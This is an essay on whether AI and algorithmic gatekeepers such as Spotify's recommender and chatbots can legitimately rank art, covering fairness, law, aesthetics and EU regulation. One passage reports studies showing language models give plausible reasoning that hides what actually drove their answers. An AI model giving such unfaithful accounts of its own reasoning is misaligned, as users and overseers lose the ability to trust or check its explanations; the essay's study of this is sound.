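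### Giving attention fairly

Lazar doubts that a streaming service can justify its power by saying it gives listeners what they want, because platforms help form the preferences they then serve. He proposes a standard he calls communicative justice. Attention is scarce, and whoever distributes a scarce good among equals has to do it fairly.

For people seeking an audience, Lazar borrows fair equality of opportunity, a principle the philosopher John Rawls applied to jobs. Talent and effort may affect how much attention people get, but morally irrelevant traits such as sex or race should not. A platform also should not serve audience members from disadvantaged groups worse than others because of their place in society. He sees no general reason to put either audiences or those seeking their attention first, so a service could sometimes justify giving musicians less equal chances if listeners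 gained a great deal.

Rawls's principle is harder to apply to songs than to jobs. An employer can test whether an electrician can wire a house, but there is no agreed test for a good song. In the Music Lab experiment, the same songs did well in some groups of listeners and badly in others, so unequal success does not show who deserved more. A streaming service can still look for particular kinds of unfairness. It could swap singers' names, for example, as researchers swapped the prestige labels on academic papers. If changing a woman's name to a man's raised a song's rank, the service would know that something was wrong without knowing how good the song was.

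A service cannot avoid these questions by refusing to judge. Lazar grants that if it listed everything in order of release, the company would not have to rate anyone's work. But users would have to do all the sorting, and whoever uploaded the most would get the most space.

### Listeners can leave

The simplest defence of a recommender is that nobody has to use it. A listener can search for songs by name, cancel the subscription or ask a friend. Dammann and Schellekens describe an optimistic view of this kind: "We're all gatekeeping together now, every time we search, click and spend". The defence has some force, because a listener today can try another service for a month, whereas a Parisian who wanted to see new painting in 1860 had little choice but the Salon. The defence also leaves people to judge their own pleasures, which critics have not always been willing to do.

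But using a service is poor evidence of agreeing with it. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) distinguishes what people want in the moment from what they want to want. Someone may intend to read more demanding novels but keep clicking on thrillers, and software that learns from clicks will offer more thrillers. Brown is mainly concerned with social media, and he reproduces a simplified ranking formula in which a share counts ten times as much as a like. Users who have never seen such a formula can hardly have agreed to it. Brown thinks recommendations can also help people learn about themselves, and he wants users to keep them but be able to control the system and know why it suggests what it does, which would make their consent more meaningful.

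A listener who switches services may also lose years of listening history and find the new service no better. Lazar argues that staying with one service counts as acceptance only if there is a reasonable alternative. If every service gave little prominence to music from small countries, a Czech listener's choice among them would not show whether she accepted that. Deciding whether an alternative is reasonable also requires some standard other than the fact that people could choose it.

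The defence is weakest against complaints from artists. A band that reaches 40 per cent of its listeners through one service risks losing them if it leaves, while the service would lose one band among a vast number. Musicians sign contracts with distributors, but a musician who refuses to sign is missing from the places where people listen. Other artists sign nothing. Satyajit Ray, who directed *Pather Panchali*, died in 1992, so he could not have agreed to let language models rank his films.

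Critics do not need artists' consent to rank their work, which limits what the objection that artists never consented to an AI gatekeeper's rankings can prove. If criticism required the artist's permission, most hostile reviews would be illegitimate. Artists' lack of consent shows only that listeners' choices cannot justify a gatekeeper's power to the artists it ranks, so that justification has to come from somewhere else.

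### The freedom to edit

Magazines and galleries do not ask artists' permission to choose among their work, and companies that run recommenders claim the same freedom. The leading U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how large social media platforms could moderate posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts. But the majority said that the First Amendment can protect compiling and curating other people's speech, and that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. The digital rights group EFF compares the platforms with bookshops, art galleries and newspapers.

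The moral case for this protection is strong, because a government that could tell every gallery what to hang would be a more dangerous gatekeeper than any gallery. A publisher who disliked *Ulysses* could only decline to print it, but a court could convict the editors who serialised it.

It is less clear how much of an AI gatekeeper's work the Constitution protects. According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, a footnote in the NetChoice majority opinion said the Court was not addressing algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online". In a separate opinion quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted that the Constitution protects people's editorial decisions when software carries them out, even if the software does most of the deleting. But she asked whether the same is true when software just shows each user whatever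 it predicts they will like. EPIC, a privacy group, concludes in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* that ranking by user behaviour is unlikely to count as expression.

On that reading, Spotify's rule about AI Personas looks like an editorial choice, because people at the company decided to hold such artists back. A recommender that only predicts whether listeners will finish a track is a doubtful case. Language models are harder to classify because developers choose the training methods, but probably nobody at OpenAI decided that *Pather Panchali* was better than *Cars 2*.

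Later rulings have not settled the matter. In August 2026 a federal judge refused requests from Google, TikTok and Meta to block a California law on recommendations to minors (MediaPost, *California Can Enforce Social Media Recommendation Restrictions, Judge Says*, 2026). The law bars platforms from using algorithms to recommend posts to minors without a parent's consent. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge regarded a personalised feed as a "mirror" of users' interests and not as free speech. The technology writer Mike Masnick objects that this protects blocking speech but not recommending it (*Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, 2026). In September a group of law professors told the appeals court that the First Amendment covers judgments about which messages belong together (MediaPost, *Watchdogs,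 Experts*, 2026). *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (Masnick, 2026) reports that the Florida case is going to trial before a judge who has again treated moderation as protected.

"Mirror" would be a poor description of a music recommender, since somebody at the company has to decide how much a save counts.

In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), a federal appeals court used the companies' own argument against them. It reasoned that if curation is a platform's own speech, the platform cannot also rely on Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. AEI's commentary *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* calls this reasoning misguided because a company can have both protections. That may be right as law, but the court's reasoning is more persuasive as a moral argument. A company that wants a critic's freedom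 ought to accept some of a critic's accountability by standing behind its choices and giving reasons for them.

Even a complete legal right to edit would not make every use of it legitimate. The First Amendment limits governments, and it would presumably protect a literary magazine that chose to review only books by men. Readers could still say that the magazine treated women unfairly. Lazar goes further, arguing that a company that governs relations between other people cannot put its rules beyond the state's reach by calling them mere self-expression. This argument applies much better to a large distributor that screens recordings for several streaming services than to a jazz station that won't play techno.

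### Could an AI have good taste?

Critics can claim authority on the ground that they know more than their readers. The classic version is David Hume's "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). Hume held that the standard is the joint verdict of true judges, people of good sense and delicate perception who have practised, made comparisons and cleared their minds of prejudice. He illustrated delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel and call it good, but one complains of a hint of leather and the other of a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap.

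A language model might do well on parts of Hume's list. It learns from more writing than anyone could read, which should help with comparison, and DeepSeek R1's scores for famous passages depended partly on the writing. Its weakness is prejudice, since authorship labels swayed AI judges even more than they swayed people in the experiment with Queneau's *Exercises in Style*. Better software might still pass Hume's test, which doesn't require the judge to be human.

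Bourdieu argued that authority in the arts comes from the recognition of fellow artists, which counts partly because it is independent of the market. Poets could come to respect an AI program's judgment on these terms. But they would have reason to ask who owned the program, since a company selling subscriptions would bring back the commercial interest they had tried to keep out.

In *Art and Its Objects*, the British philosopher Richard Wollheim described a principle that judgments of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects". Greater accuracy would not satisfy this condition. The models that ranked films from titles and dates clearly did not meet it. A model that processes a whole novel has access to the text, but nobody has shown that it experiences anything in doing so. If it does not, then by this principle it has no aesthetic judgment of its own, however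 well it writes about the novel.

Philosophers disagree about how far the principle holds in their debate about aesthetic testimony, which means learning about a work's merits from someone else. Aaron Meskin has argued that such testimony can provide knowledge, and that people distrust it because so much of it is unreliable. Robert Hopkins has defended the more pessimistic view that even if testimony could provide this knowledge, a norm bars people from relying on it to judge a work. Both views fit the ordinary sense that it is reasonable to watch *Pather Panchali* because a well-informed friend calls it a masterpiece, but odd to call it a masterpiece without having seen it.

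An AI that suggests films therefore needs less authority than one that judges their worth. To make good suggestions, it needs only a record of picking films that people turn out to value. To judge films, it would also have to meet Wollheim's condition, if he was right. Nguyen (2026) quotes the literary scholar Leif Weatherby in *Why We Like Things*, who points out that language models already incorporate "judgments of taste", from literary criticism to people's ratings of answers. In that respect, a model passes on other people's testimony. It would do this better if it named the critics, because users could then decide whether to trust them.

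Critics can be useful even to readers who do not take their word for anything. A good critic points to something in the work, such as an echo between two chapters, and readers look and decide for themselves. An AI could do this whether or not it experiences anything, because readers can check the text for the echo.

Knowledge of this kind is a good reason to listen to someone, but it does not give them a right to rule. Lazar imagines an advanced AI that manages all public communication, protects everyone's rights and distributes attention fairly. He argues that people would still have to ask what entitled it to do so. Monteith needed no public mandate to publish Golding, because Faber was one publisher among many. That justification would not apply to a program that every publisher used to reject manuscripts, however good its selections were.

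### If critics never deserved their authority

A sceptic could reply that this holds AI to a standard that people never met. In *Distinction* (1979), Bourdieu argued that refined taste serves "a social function of legitimating social differences". Children of educated families learn early to enjoy the right things, and others mistake this advantage for personal merit. If critics' authority came from social privilege, it was never legitimate, and an AI that replaces them only has to do no worse than they did. VIDA's counts of the authors reviewed in literary magazines give the sceptic plenty of support.

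How far this argument goes depends on which part of Bourdieu's case one accepts. Michael Rushton, in *Reckoning with Pierre Bourdieu and Cultural Policy*, separates a claim about society, that people use taste to gain social advantage, from a claim about art, that aesthetic judgments are only personal preferences. Either could be true without the other. Rushton doubts that taste in art matters much for getting ahead today, and he wonders what evidence could refute the social claim. He disputes the claim about art with a distinction from Kant. Someone who prefers pinot noir to malbec does not expect others to agree, but someone who calls Chopin's nocturnes beautiful means that others ought to find them beautiful too.

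If only the social claim is true, critics' judgments mix insight with prejudice. The sensible response is to reduce the prejudice, and a model that learned its verdicts from the same critics is unlikely to help. If the claim about art is also true, nobody can be mistaken about how good a novel is. The sceptic then cannot complain that critics overlooked excellent novels by women or working-class writers, only that they overlooked novels that some people would have liked. Rushton similarly concludes that arts councils would have no reason to fund one artist over another.

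The sceptic is right to compare AI gatekeepers with actual critics and editors. This comparison is a good argument for letting a publisher use software to sort manuscripts that nobody would otherwise read. But if an unfair program replaces an equally unfair jury, the people the jury shut out still have a complaint.

### What audiences and artists accept

Much of the recent polling is about AI as a maker of art rather than a judge of it. In November 2025 Deezer published an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries. In a listening test, 97 per cent could not tell fully AI-generated music from human-made music, and 80 per cent wanted fully AI-generated music to be clearly labelled. Most people therefore wanted somebody to sort music by origin, although very few could have checked the results by ear. The survey is evidence that people support labelling, which Deezer already did, but not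 that they trust Deezer's software.

*Making Sense of Recommendations* (2019), by Michael Yeomans and colleagues, found that software was better than strangers, friends or family at predicting which jokes people would find funny. People were still reluctant to rely on it, partly because they thought human recommendations were easier to understand.

The evidence about artists comes largely from protests, such as the one that made Angry Robot drop its sorting program. Artists who object are easier to notice than those who don't mind, so protests cannot show what most writers think.

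Even a large and careful survey could not show that an AI gatekeeper's power was justified. The people in the joke experiment were wary of the better predictor, and a convincing but false explanation might have persuaded them to trust a worse one. People also accept things they have not noticed, so if listeners know little about disparities in music recommendations, as the Italian study found, their silence does not show that they approve. And listeners can easily tolerate a system whose harms fall on musicians they never hear.

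Lazar argues that people give a power some endorsement if they could resist it without losing much and choose not to. If a streaming service let listeners turn off personalisation with one tap and explained clearly what would change, the number who left it on would be better evidence of acceptance than the number who kept their subscriptions.

### Who gives permission and who gets an explanation

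Lazar argues that the right to govern comes from the community that lives under the power, through democratic procedures, because otherwise a few people set the terms on which everyone else communicates. One objection is that majorities can be bad judges of art. Visitors to the Salon des Refusés would probably have voted to uphold the jury's rejections. Giving the decisions to governments is no safer, and Lazar considers states the biggest threat to communicative justice as well as its main guarantors.

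He proposes that elected governments set broad aims for platforms and hold them to those aims, while staying out of daily decisions. Citizens would not vote on individual works or posts. The platforms could be public bodies independent of the government, like the BBC, or private companies with better incentives. Britain has applied a similar idea to taste. Nguyen describes how the politician William Ewart persuaded Parliament in 1835 to investigate ways to improve the nation's knowledge of art and design. The committee's report led to publicly funded design schools and to museums such as the V&A, which Members of Parliament could support without voting on what to put in them.

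A streaming service is harder to authorise, because its users live in many countries and no single legislature represents them all. Lazar also warns against consultations in which a company asks for the public's views but keeps control of the agenda and the result. He allows that, until better arrangements exist, a private company can have temporary authority if it is competent, sincerely pursues communicative justice and has no adequate replacement. It should also help bring about the regulation that would give its authority a democratic basis. A streaming service could rank music legitimately for now if it met these conditions, but not if it pursued only revenue.

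Whoever holds the power has to let other people check whether it is being used properly. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, imagines a town that has a computer choose 100 special constables at random. The computer notifies only those it has chosen, and nobody keeps a record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter that she did not drop. She cannot check whether he is a constable, so Lazar argues that the town has failed to give him authority over her. A musician is in a similar position if a distributor tells her that its software found signs of AI in her song, but not what the signs were or how often the software is wrong.

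In Lazar's account, those in power owe explanations mainly to the public, not only to the people whom a particular decision affects. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to tell from the explanation whether the powerful are acting properly, without understanding every technical detail. Where single decisions matter little but their combined effect is large, it may be enough to explain the system as a whole. For example, a streaming service could tell the public what its ranking rewards, who decided that, and how often it wrongly labels human artists as AI, without having to write to every musician.

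Companies can fairly reply that such openness would help people cheat, like the promoter whose competition had fans replaying a song. A service could reduce this risk by keeping its exact formula private while publishing its aims, its error rates and its results for different groups of artists. This would still make manipulation somewhat easier, but outsiders could see whether the service was treating some groups of artists worse than others.

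Critics have usually had to give reasons to do their job, though companies could also point out that publishers have not, and that Faber never published its reasons for rejecting a novel. Lazar uses the term "accidental virtue" for a moral benefit that a practice produces just by working the way it does. Laws have to be public, for example, because people cannot follow rules they have never heard of. Criticism has a similar virtue, since a reviewer who wants people to read a novel has to persuade them, and so prints reasons that others can attack. A streaming service does not have to persuade anyone, because the next song starts automatically. Its reasons for the choice may therefore stay private unless the company publishes them or is made to.

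## Can AI gatekeepers be held to account and overruled?

Streaming services publish some of their reasons, and European law requires many online platforms to do so, but an artist may not be able to do much with those reasons. A signed review gives a novelist specific claims to dispute and a named critic to answer. An AI gatekeeper also has an identifiable company behind it, but the company's reputation rests on millions of rankings, and the reasons it publishes are seldom about any one of them.

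### What Spotify tells listeners

In a guide for listeners, Spotify (2026) lists the inputs to its recommendations. It calls the "taste profile" the most important input, and builds it from what a person searches for, plays, skips and saves. Other inputs include the person's location, age, language and device, the behaviour of other users, and features of the music such as genre and release date. Spotify says the importance of each input may vary over time.

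Even if all of this is true, a musician may still be unable to tell why her song ranks where it does. In the earlier example of songs A and B, the order depended on how much the service valued a save. Spotify's guide mentions saving but gives no weights, so it is consistent with either order. To dispute her song's position, she would need to know what change would have made it rank higher, and she can't work that out from a list of inputs.

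The law requires little more. Article 27 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires online platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language, along with any options for changing them. These parameters must explain why the platform suggests certain information, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The law firm Freshfields' guide, *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, adds that platforms must explain the parameters' relative importance but need not describe every one.

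Listeners can learn more by trying the controls themselves. Spotify lets them reject a recommendation, exclude a playlist from their taste profile, or (if they pay) block a song for 30 days. But they can misjudge what these controls do. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which controls with no real effect could make users more satisfied, and users failed to notice large effects from controls that worked. A company could show whether its controls work by publishing measurements, such as how much less often people hear an artist after rejecting one of the artist's songs.

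### A model's account of itself

Chatbots give reasons much more readily. Someone who asks why *Pather Panchali* is better than *Cars 2* will get a fluent paragraph about both films. Anyone who has watched them can assess its argument. But it is very hard to check whether the paragraph describes what caused the model's verdict, and the evidence that such explanations are accurate is poor.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question, and they justified the choice with plausible reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to exam questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude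 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages may be out of date, but anyone can repeat the method. The experiment on academic papers found a similar gap, since telling models to ignore prestige changed their explanations more than their recommendations.

People cannot reliably report their own motives either. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. A critic may similarly blame a novel's ending for a dislike caused by a bad mood.

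The reasons critics gave in signed reviews were useful because they committed the critic to a standard. A reviewer who condemns one novel for its sentimental ending can expect questions after praising another that ends the same way. A chatbot gives its reasons in private conversations, so the public can't hold it to them, and it may apply a different standard to the next user. Chatbots therefore provide only part of the accountability that signed reviews did.

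Experiments could replace some of what is missing. Suppose a company says its manuscript tool ignores an author's previous publisher. A tester could submit 1,000 manuscripts twice, listing a famous previous publisher one time and an obscure one the other. The tester could also submit identical versions twice to measure how much the scores vary by chance. If the famous name raised scores by more than that, the company's claim would be false, whatever reasons the tool gave. In this respect, software is easier to hold to account than a critic, who would remember the book from the first reading.

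### A lower royalty for a better chance

A streaming service with a conflict of interest cannot step aside as a prize juror can, because it has nobody else to do the ranking. Disclosure is therefore the traditional check most likely to work for streaming services, and Spotify's Discovery Mode is a good test of whether it does.

According to Spotify's *Discovery Mode*, an artist or label picks songs to prioritise, and Spotify adds that choice as a signal to the algorithms behind personalised listening. The signal makes a recommendation more likely but does not guarantee it, and Spotify still takes into account whether listeners lose interest. Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts* explains that the feature works in Radio, in Autoplay (which continues when an album or playlist ends) and in personalised Mixes, but not in editors' playlists. Spotify charges nothing in advance but takes a commission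 on the song's streams in those places. The IP Press' *Capolongo v. Spotify and Platform-Controlled Dispute Design* puts the commission at 30 per cent of the royalties.

The commission applies to all of the song's streams there, including those it would have had anyway. A song that would have had 1,000 streams a month therefore needs about 1,430 to earn the same, since 70 per cent of 1,430 is about 1,000. It needs fewer if new listeners go on to play the artist's music elsewhere at the full rate. Spotify says this often happens, and that artists on average see 50 per cent more saves and 37 per cent more follows in the first month. Spotify, as the seller, produced these averages itself, using statistical modelling that it does not describe.

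Spotify also presents the feature as open to artists at any stage of their career because it needs no budget. But Proton's *What is Spotify Discovery Mode*, a distributor's help page, gives a minimum of 25,000 monthly listeners, so a beginner would have to reach that number without the feature.

When Spotify began testing the feature, the House Judiciary Committee (2021) wrote to the company's chief executive, Daniel Ek, about a possible "race to the bottom" in royalties. An example with two bands that each get 1,000 plays shows how this could happen. If only one joins, it might get 1,600 plays, which earn as much as 1,120 at the full rate, while the other gets 400. If both join, neither has an advantage, and each gets 1,000 plays, which earn as much as 700 at the full rate. Each band earns more by joining, whatever the other does, but when both join, they each earn 30 per cent less than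 if neither had.

*Dance to My Tune!* (Gambato and Sandrini, 2025) reaches a similar result with a fuller economic model of one streaming platform, two competing labels, and listeners who can either choose songs themselves, which takes effort, or let the platform choose background music. The platform gains by steering background listening towards whichever label's music costs it less. Discovery Mode lets it steer more strongly, so listeners spend more effort correcting what they hear. A small label that the platform had neglected may benefit, but a label that the platform already favours may accept the lower rate only to stop its rival from taking its place, in which case only the platform gains. The model assumes a service with no competitors and inattentive background listeners, and it does not measure how much anyone has lost.

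The American payola law of 1960 does not cover Spotify because Spotify is not a broadcaster. Spotify does tell listeners in its guide that commercial considerations, such as the cost of content, may influence recommendations, and it gives Discovery Mode as an example. That is more than disc jockeys disclosed in 1958, but it doesn't show listeners which songs have a deal behind them. If four of the twenty songs in a Radio session are in Discovery Mode, a listener who has read the guide has reason to suspect all twenty, because nothing identifies the four.

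A small mark beside the four would be a better disclosure, and it should not be hard to add, since Spotify has to identify those streams to charge for them.

### The lawsuit that went to arbitration

On 4 November 2025 a subscriber, Genevieve Capolongo, sued Spotify in New York over the feature. In *Genevieve Capolongo v Spotify* (2025), her lawyers called the feature a modern, algorithmic form of pay-for-play. She said she preferred music outside the mainstream but that Spotify kept recommending Drake, Zach Bryan and Justin Bieber. She wanted the court to make Spotify disclose when commercial deals influenced a recommendation. Her own losses came to between $5 and $21. Spotify called the suit nonsense, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify calls ‘payola’ lawsuit ‘nonsense’ as class action targets playlist practices*.

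The court did not decide the question. On 30 April 2026 Judge John Koeltl sent the dispute to private arbitration, dismissed the class claims for good, and paused the case until the arbitration ends (Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit* quotes his order). Capolongo had accepted Spotify's terms when she opened her account in 2021 and kept using the service after two notices of changes. Those terms forbid users to sue as a group. Few people will hire a lawyer to recover $21, so the ban on group claims protects Spotify about as well as a ruling in its favour would have, and arbitration keeps the evidence out of open court.

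Lawyers can try to get round such a ban by filing thousands of individual claims at once. The firm Labaton Keller Sucharow, in *Did Spotify Mislead You About Personalized Music Recommendations?* (2026), invited Spotify users to sign up for a possible $500 or more, and has since stopped taking clients. Spotify's terms include a procedure for mass claims. As The IP Press describes it, each side picks 25 cases to go first while the rest wait. A retired judge then tries to mediate, after which each side picks another 50. If 10,000 listeners filed claims, 9,850 would still be waiting after both rounds. The terms might be harder to enforce in Europe, where consumer law allows courts to review standard contracts for unfairness.

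Public officials can investigate streaming services without a subscriber's signature. On 22 April 2026 the attorney general of Texas, Ken Paxton, demanded information from Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music and YouTube Music about possible payola. Complete Music Update's *Music streaming services targeted as Texas Attorney General launches payola investigation* reports that he is looking for undisclosed deals that affect playlists or rankings. The law firm Benesch thinks the authorities may not have to prove that a service intended to deceive anyone or that any listener relied on what it said. The investigation could examine the practice that Capolongo's lawsuit left unexamined, though it does not itself establish wrongdoing.

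### When the service makes the music

Disclosure rules catch payments from outsiders. They work less well when the gatekeeper owns what it promotes, as the radio regulator found in 1961 when it dropped its proposal on broadcasters' own financial interests. *Post-Userist Recommender Systems* (Burke and Sylvester, 2024) argues that generative AI will make it normal for gatekeepers to own what they promote.

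Burke and Sylvester argue that a service that recommends songs or films has a financial incentive to shrink the role of creators. It pays much of its revenue to the people who made the works, and if it can generate works itself, it can replace those payments with spending on servers and software. They add that the usual way of designing recommenders does nothing to counter this incentive, because designers measure only whether each user gets items that suit them. By that measure, a list of existing songs and a list of songs generated on the spot are equally good if the listener likes both.

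A music service could have a strong incentive to steer listeners toward music it owns. Suppose it earns $100, pays $70 in royalties, spends $25 on everything else and keeps $5. If it moves a tenth of listening to its own music, it saves $7 in royalties, minus the cost of making that music. Its profit could more than double without any new subscribers.

They consider the objection that people who write prompts for AI systems are the new creators. They reply that such people have not gained that status, and that platforms tend to hide generated work behind invented artists. The second point is less accurate now than it was in 2024, because Deezer now labels AI tracks and Spotify puts a badge on AI Personas.

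The prediction could still hold even though both services now hold back much AI music, because it concerns music that the service owns. A service still owes royalties on an AI track that a stranger uploads, so it saves nothing by recommending it. It can therefore restrict other people's AI music and still have good reason to make its own. Gambato and Sandrini mention the journalist Liz Pelly's suggestion that Spotify has commissioned cheap music from outside companies for its background playlists. If so, the incentive predates generative AI.

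Companies may not act on this incentive, because subscribers want particular singers and record companies could withdraw their catalogues from a service that pushed them aside. The danger is greater for music that people hardly notice, such as playlists for sleeping or studying. The singer Tift Merritt, in the foreword to *Platform Accountability in the Age of AI, Music Streaming, and Digital Media* (Bahl, Colangelo and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University student project, says she earns about $30 from 100,000 Spotify streams and asks why musicians should take part at all.

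Burke and Sylvester want designers to judge recommenders partly by the relationships these systems build between artists and audiences. A regulator could start with something easier to measure and require each service to label the works it owns and publish what share of its recommendations go to them. A rise in that share from, say, 2 to 12 per cent would be worth explaining, even if listeners had not complained.

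### Which demotions an artist can appeal

An artist can contest a decision only after learning of it. Leerssen (2023), in *An end to shadow banning?*, explains why it is hard for artists to notice when a platform demotes their work without removing it. The maker of a removed video soon sees that it gets no views, but a demoted video just gets fewer, which can also happen because people have tired of it or it has new competition. YouTube creators used to be unsure which of their videos could earn advertising money. After YouTube started telling them for each video in 2018, they quickly began to criticise its decisions as inconsistent and to organise against them.

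The DSA makes this kind of notice mandatory. Most of the rules below exempt very small companies. A "very large" service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| DSA rule | What it requires | Services it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Article 17 | Notice and reasons for each sanction, including demotion | Services that host users' content |
| Article 20 | Free internal complaints for at least six months | Online platforms |
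| Article 21 | Access to outside dispute settlement | Online platforms |
| Article 27 | Main parameters of recommender systems | Online platforms, but not search engines |
| Articles 34 to 37 | Risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, yearly outside audits | Very large platforms and search engines |
| Article 38 | A version of each recommender that does not use profiling | Very large platforms and search engines |
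| Article 40 | Data for regulators and researchers | Very large platforms and search engines |

Artists can therefore appeal some demotions. Article 20, as worded in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, covers only decisions that a platform took because it considered the work illegal or against its terms, so ordinary ranking does not qualify. Leerssen proposes distinguishing demotion from ordinary ranking by treating as demotions the adjustments that a platform makes after its system has calculated how relevant an item is to users.

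Suppose a platform's system gives a dance video a score of 0.8, and a moderation program then halves it to 0.4 for supposed nudity. (Leerssen cites a case in which Facebook's software classified a picture of onions as overtly sexual.) The maker should get a notice and can complain. Another dance video starts at 0.4 because the system predicts that few people will finish it. The two videos have the same score and perhaps the same audience, but the second maker has no moderation decision to appeal.

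Platforms could use this distinction to avoid the DSA's complaint rules. An AI Persona on Spotify breaks no rule by having a realistic invented face, and Deezer accepts the AI tracks that it stops recommending. A company could therefore argue that holding such music back is a choice about what to recommend, not a sanction. The appeals that Spotify offers against its badges might then be voluntary, and it could withdraw them. An artist could answer that the company examines a particular work or profile before deciding, which looks much more like moderation than ordinary ranking. No court appears to have settled this, so an artist who relied on that argument would be taking a risk.

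Platforms are also exempt from sending reasons when they act against spam, or "deceptive high-volume commercial content". Leerssen considers this exemption narrow, but the mass uploads that streaming services complain about fit it quite well. A service that wrongly classed a real musician's recordings as spam might also think it need not tell her.

Where the right to complain does apply, a platform cannot leave the decision to software alone. An artist whose complaint fails can go to an outside settlement body. According to Wikipedia's article on the *Digital Services Act*, these bodies cannot bind either side, though both must engage in good faith. The European Commission has reported that in the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of those they closed. This shows that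 outside review changes results, but not that platforms get half of all decisions wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to go this far.

### Chatbots, music services and the AI Act

The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information at its users' request and spreads it to the public. YouTube clearly fits, and the Commission has treated it as a very large platform since 2023. Spotify is a harder case because it gets most of its music from labels and distributors under licence. It hosts some user material, such as playlists, but it is debatable whether a licensed song counts as something a user asked it to store. Spotify was not on the Commission's 2025 list of very large platforms, so the rules on audits, researchers' access to data and recommendations without profiling did not apply to it. When musicians reach Spotify through a distributor, any notice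 may also go to the distributor rather than to them.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brought it under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act. Its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so there are no audits yet.

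The designation rests on ChatGPT's ability to search the web, but many conversations do not involve a search, and it is unclear whether the designation covers a model that recommends ten novels from memory. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. They also point out that the law lists media pluralism among the risks, so an assessment should consider which publishers ChatGPT cites. The law does not list literature or music. But it covers harm to fundamental rights generally, and the EU's charter of rights protects both freedom of the arts and equal treatment, so a risk assessment that left out novelists would be open to challenge.

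The EU's AI Act (2024) does much less. Its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems in listed areas such as education, employment, essential services and policing. Ionescu and colleagues illustrate how to evaluate ranking systems under the new laws with school admissions, which fall under education. The list does not include recommending songs, ranking films or judging prizes. An orchestra that used software to sift job applicants would have to meet the high-risk rules. A publisher that used it to sift manuscripts probably would not, because the tool scores a book and not a candidate, though someone could argue otherwise because the employment heading also mentions access to self-employment. The act's right to an explanation of individual decisions applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not help most artists.

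Other parts of the act affect culture indirectly. Companies have to tell people when they are talking to a machine, mark AI-generated images and sound, and, if they develop general-purpose models, publish a summary of their training material. A summary might show that a model learned about Bengali cinema mainly from English-language websites, but it would not give a director any right to object.

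### Counting from outside

VIDA's volunteers could count reviews of books by men and women because magazines print their contents pages. A similar count for AI gatekeepers would require access to data, because it would cover millions of private playlists and conversations.

Article 40 of the DSA offers two kinds of data access. Researchers, including those at non-profit groups, can ask for data that is already publicly accessible on a very large service. Researchers vetted by the authorities can also request internal data to study the risks that the law covers. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is using the second route to investigate whether Google's AI-written summaries take readers away from news sites. A similar study could ask whether chatbots' summaries take readers away from book reviews.

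Internal data matters because an outsider's test questions may not resemble real ones. A researcher can ask a chatbot for novels 10,000 times from new accounts, but only the company knows what people ask and how their history changes the answers. Ionescu and colleagues also point out that companies change their systems often, so an audit may describe a version that no longer exists. One audit a year may be too few. The companies also pay for the audits that the DSA requires, which could bias the auditors, much as payola biased radio disc jockeys.

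The Commission has enforced these rules, though slowly. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million over its paid verification badges, its advertising records and its obstruction of researchers' access to public data. This was the first fine under the DSA, more than two years after its rules began to apply to the largest platforms. The case did not concern how X ranks anyone's work.

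### A novelist the chatbot never mentions

A hypothetical novelist in Ghent writes about family and grief. Her third book had a few good reviews and sold modestly. When readers ask a chatbot for recent fiction on these subjects, its answers never include her. She finds out when a friend asks it for recommendations.

She has no decision to appeal. No moderator judged her book, no rule excluded it, and the chatbot sent no notice because, as far as anyone can tell, there was no action to notify her of. Even if the DSA's complaint rules applied to search engines, she would have no sanction to complain about. She could ask the chatbot why it left her out, but it would probably produce a plausible reason on the spot, or apologise and praise the book.

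She cannot easily show that anything is wrong, either. Suppose 10,000 recent novels fit such requests and each answer names ten. If every novel had an equal chance, hers would appear in one answer in 1,000 on average. Even if her friend asked 300 times, there would be a 74 per cent chance that none of the answers named it (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74), so its absence would be almost no evidence of unfair treatment.

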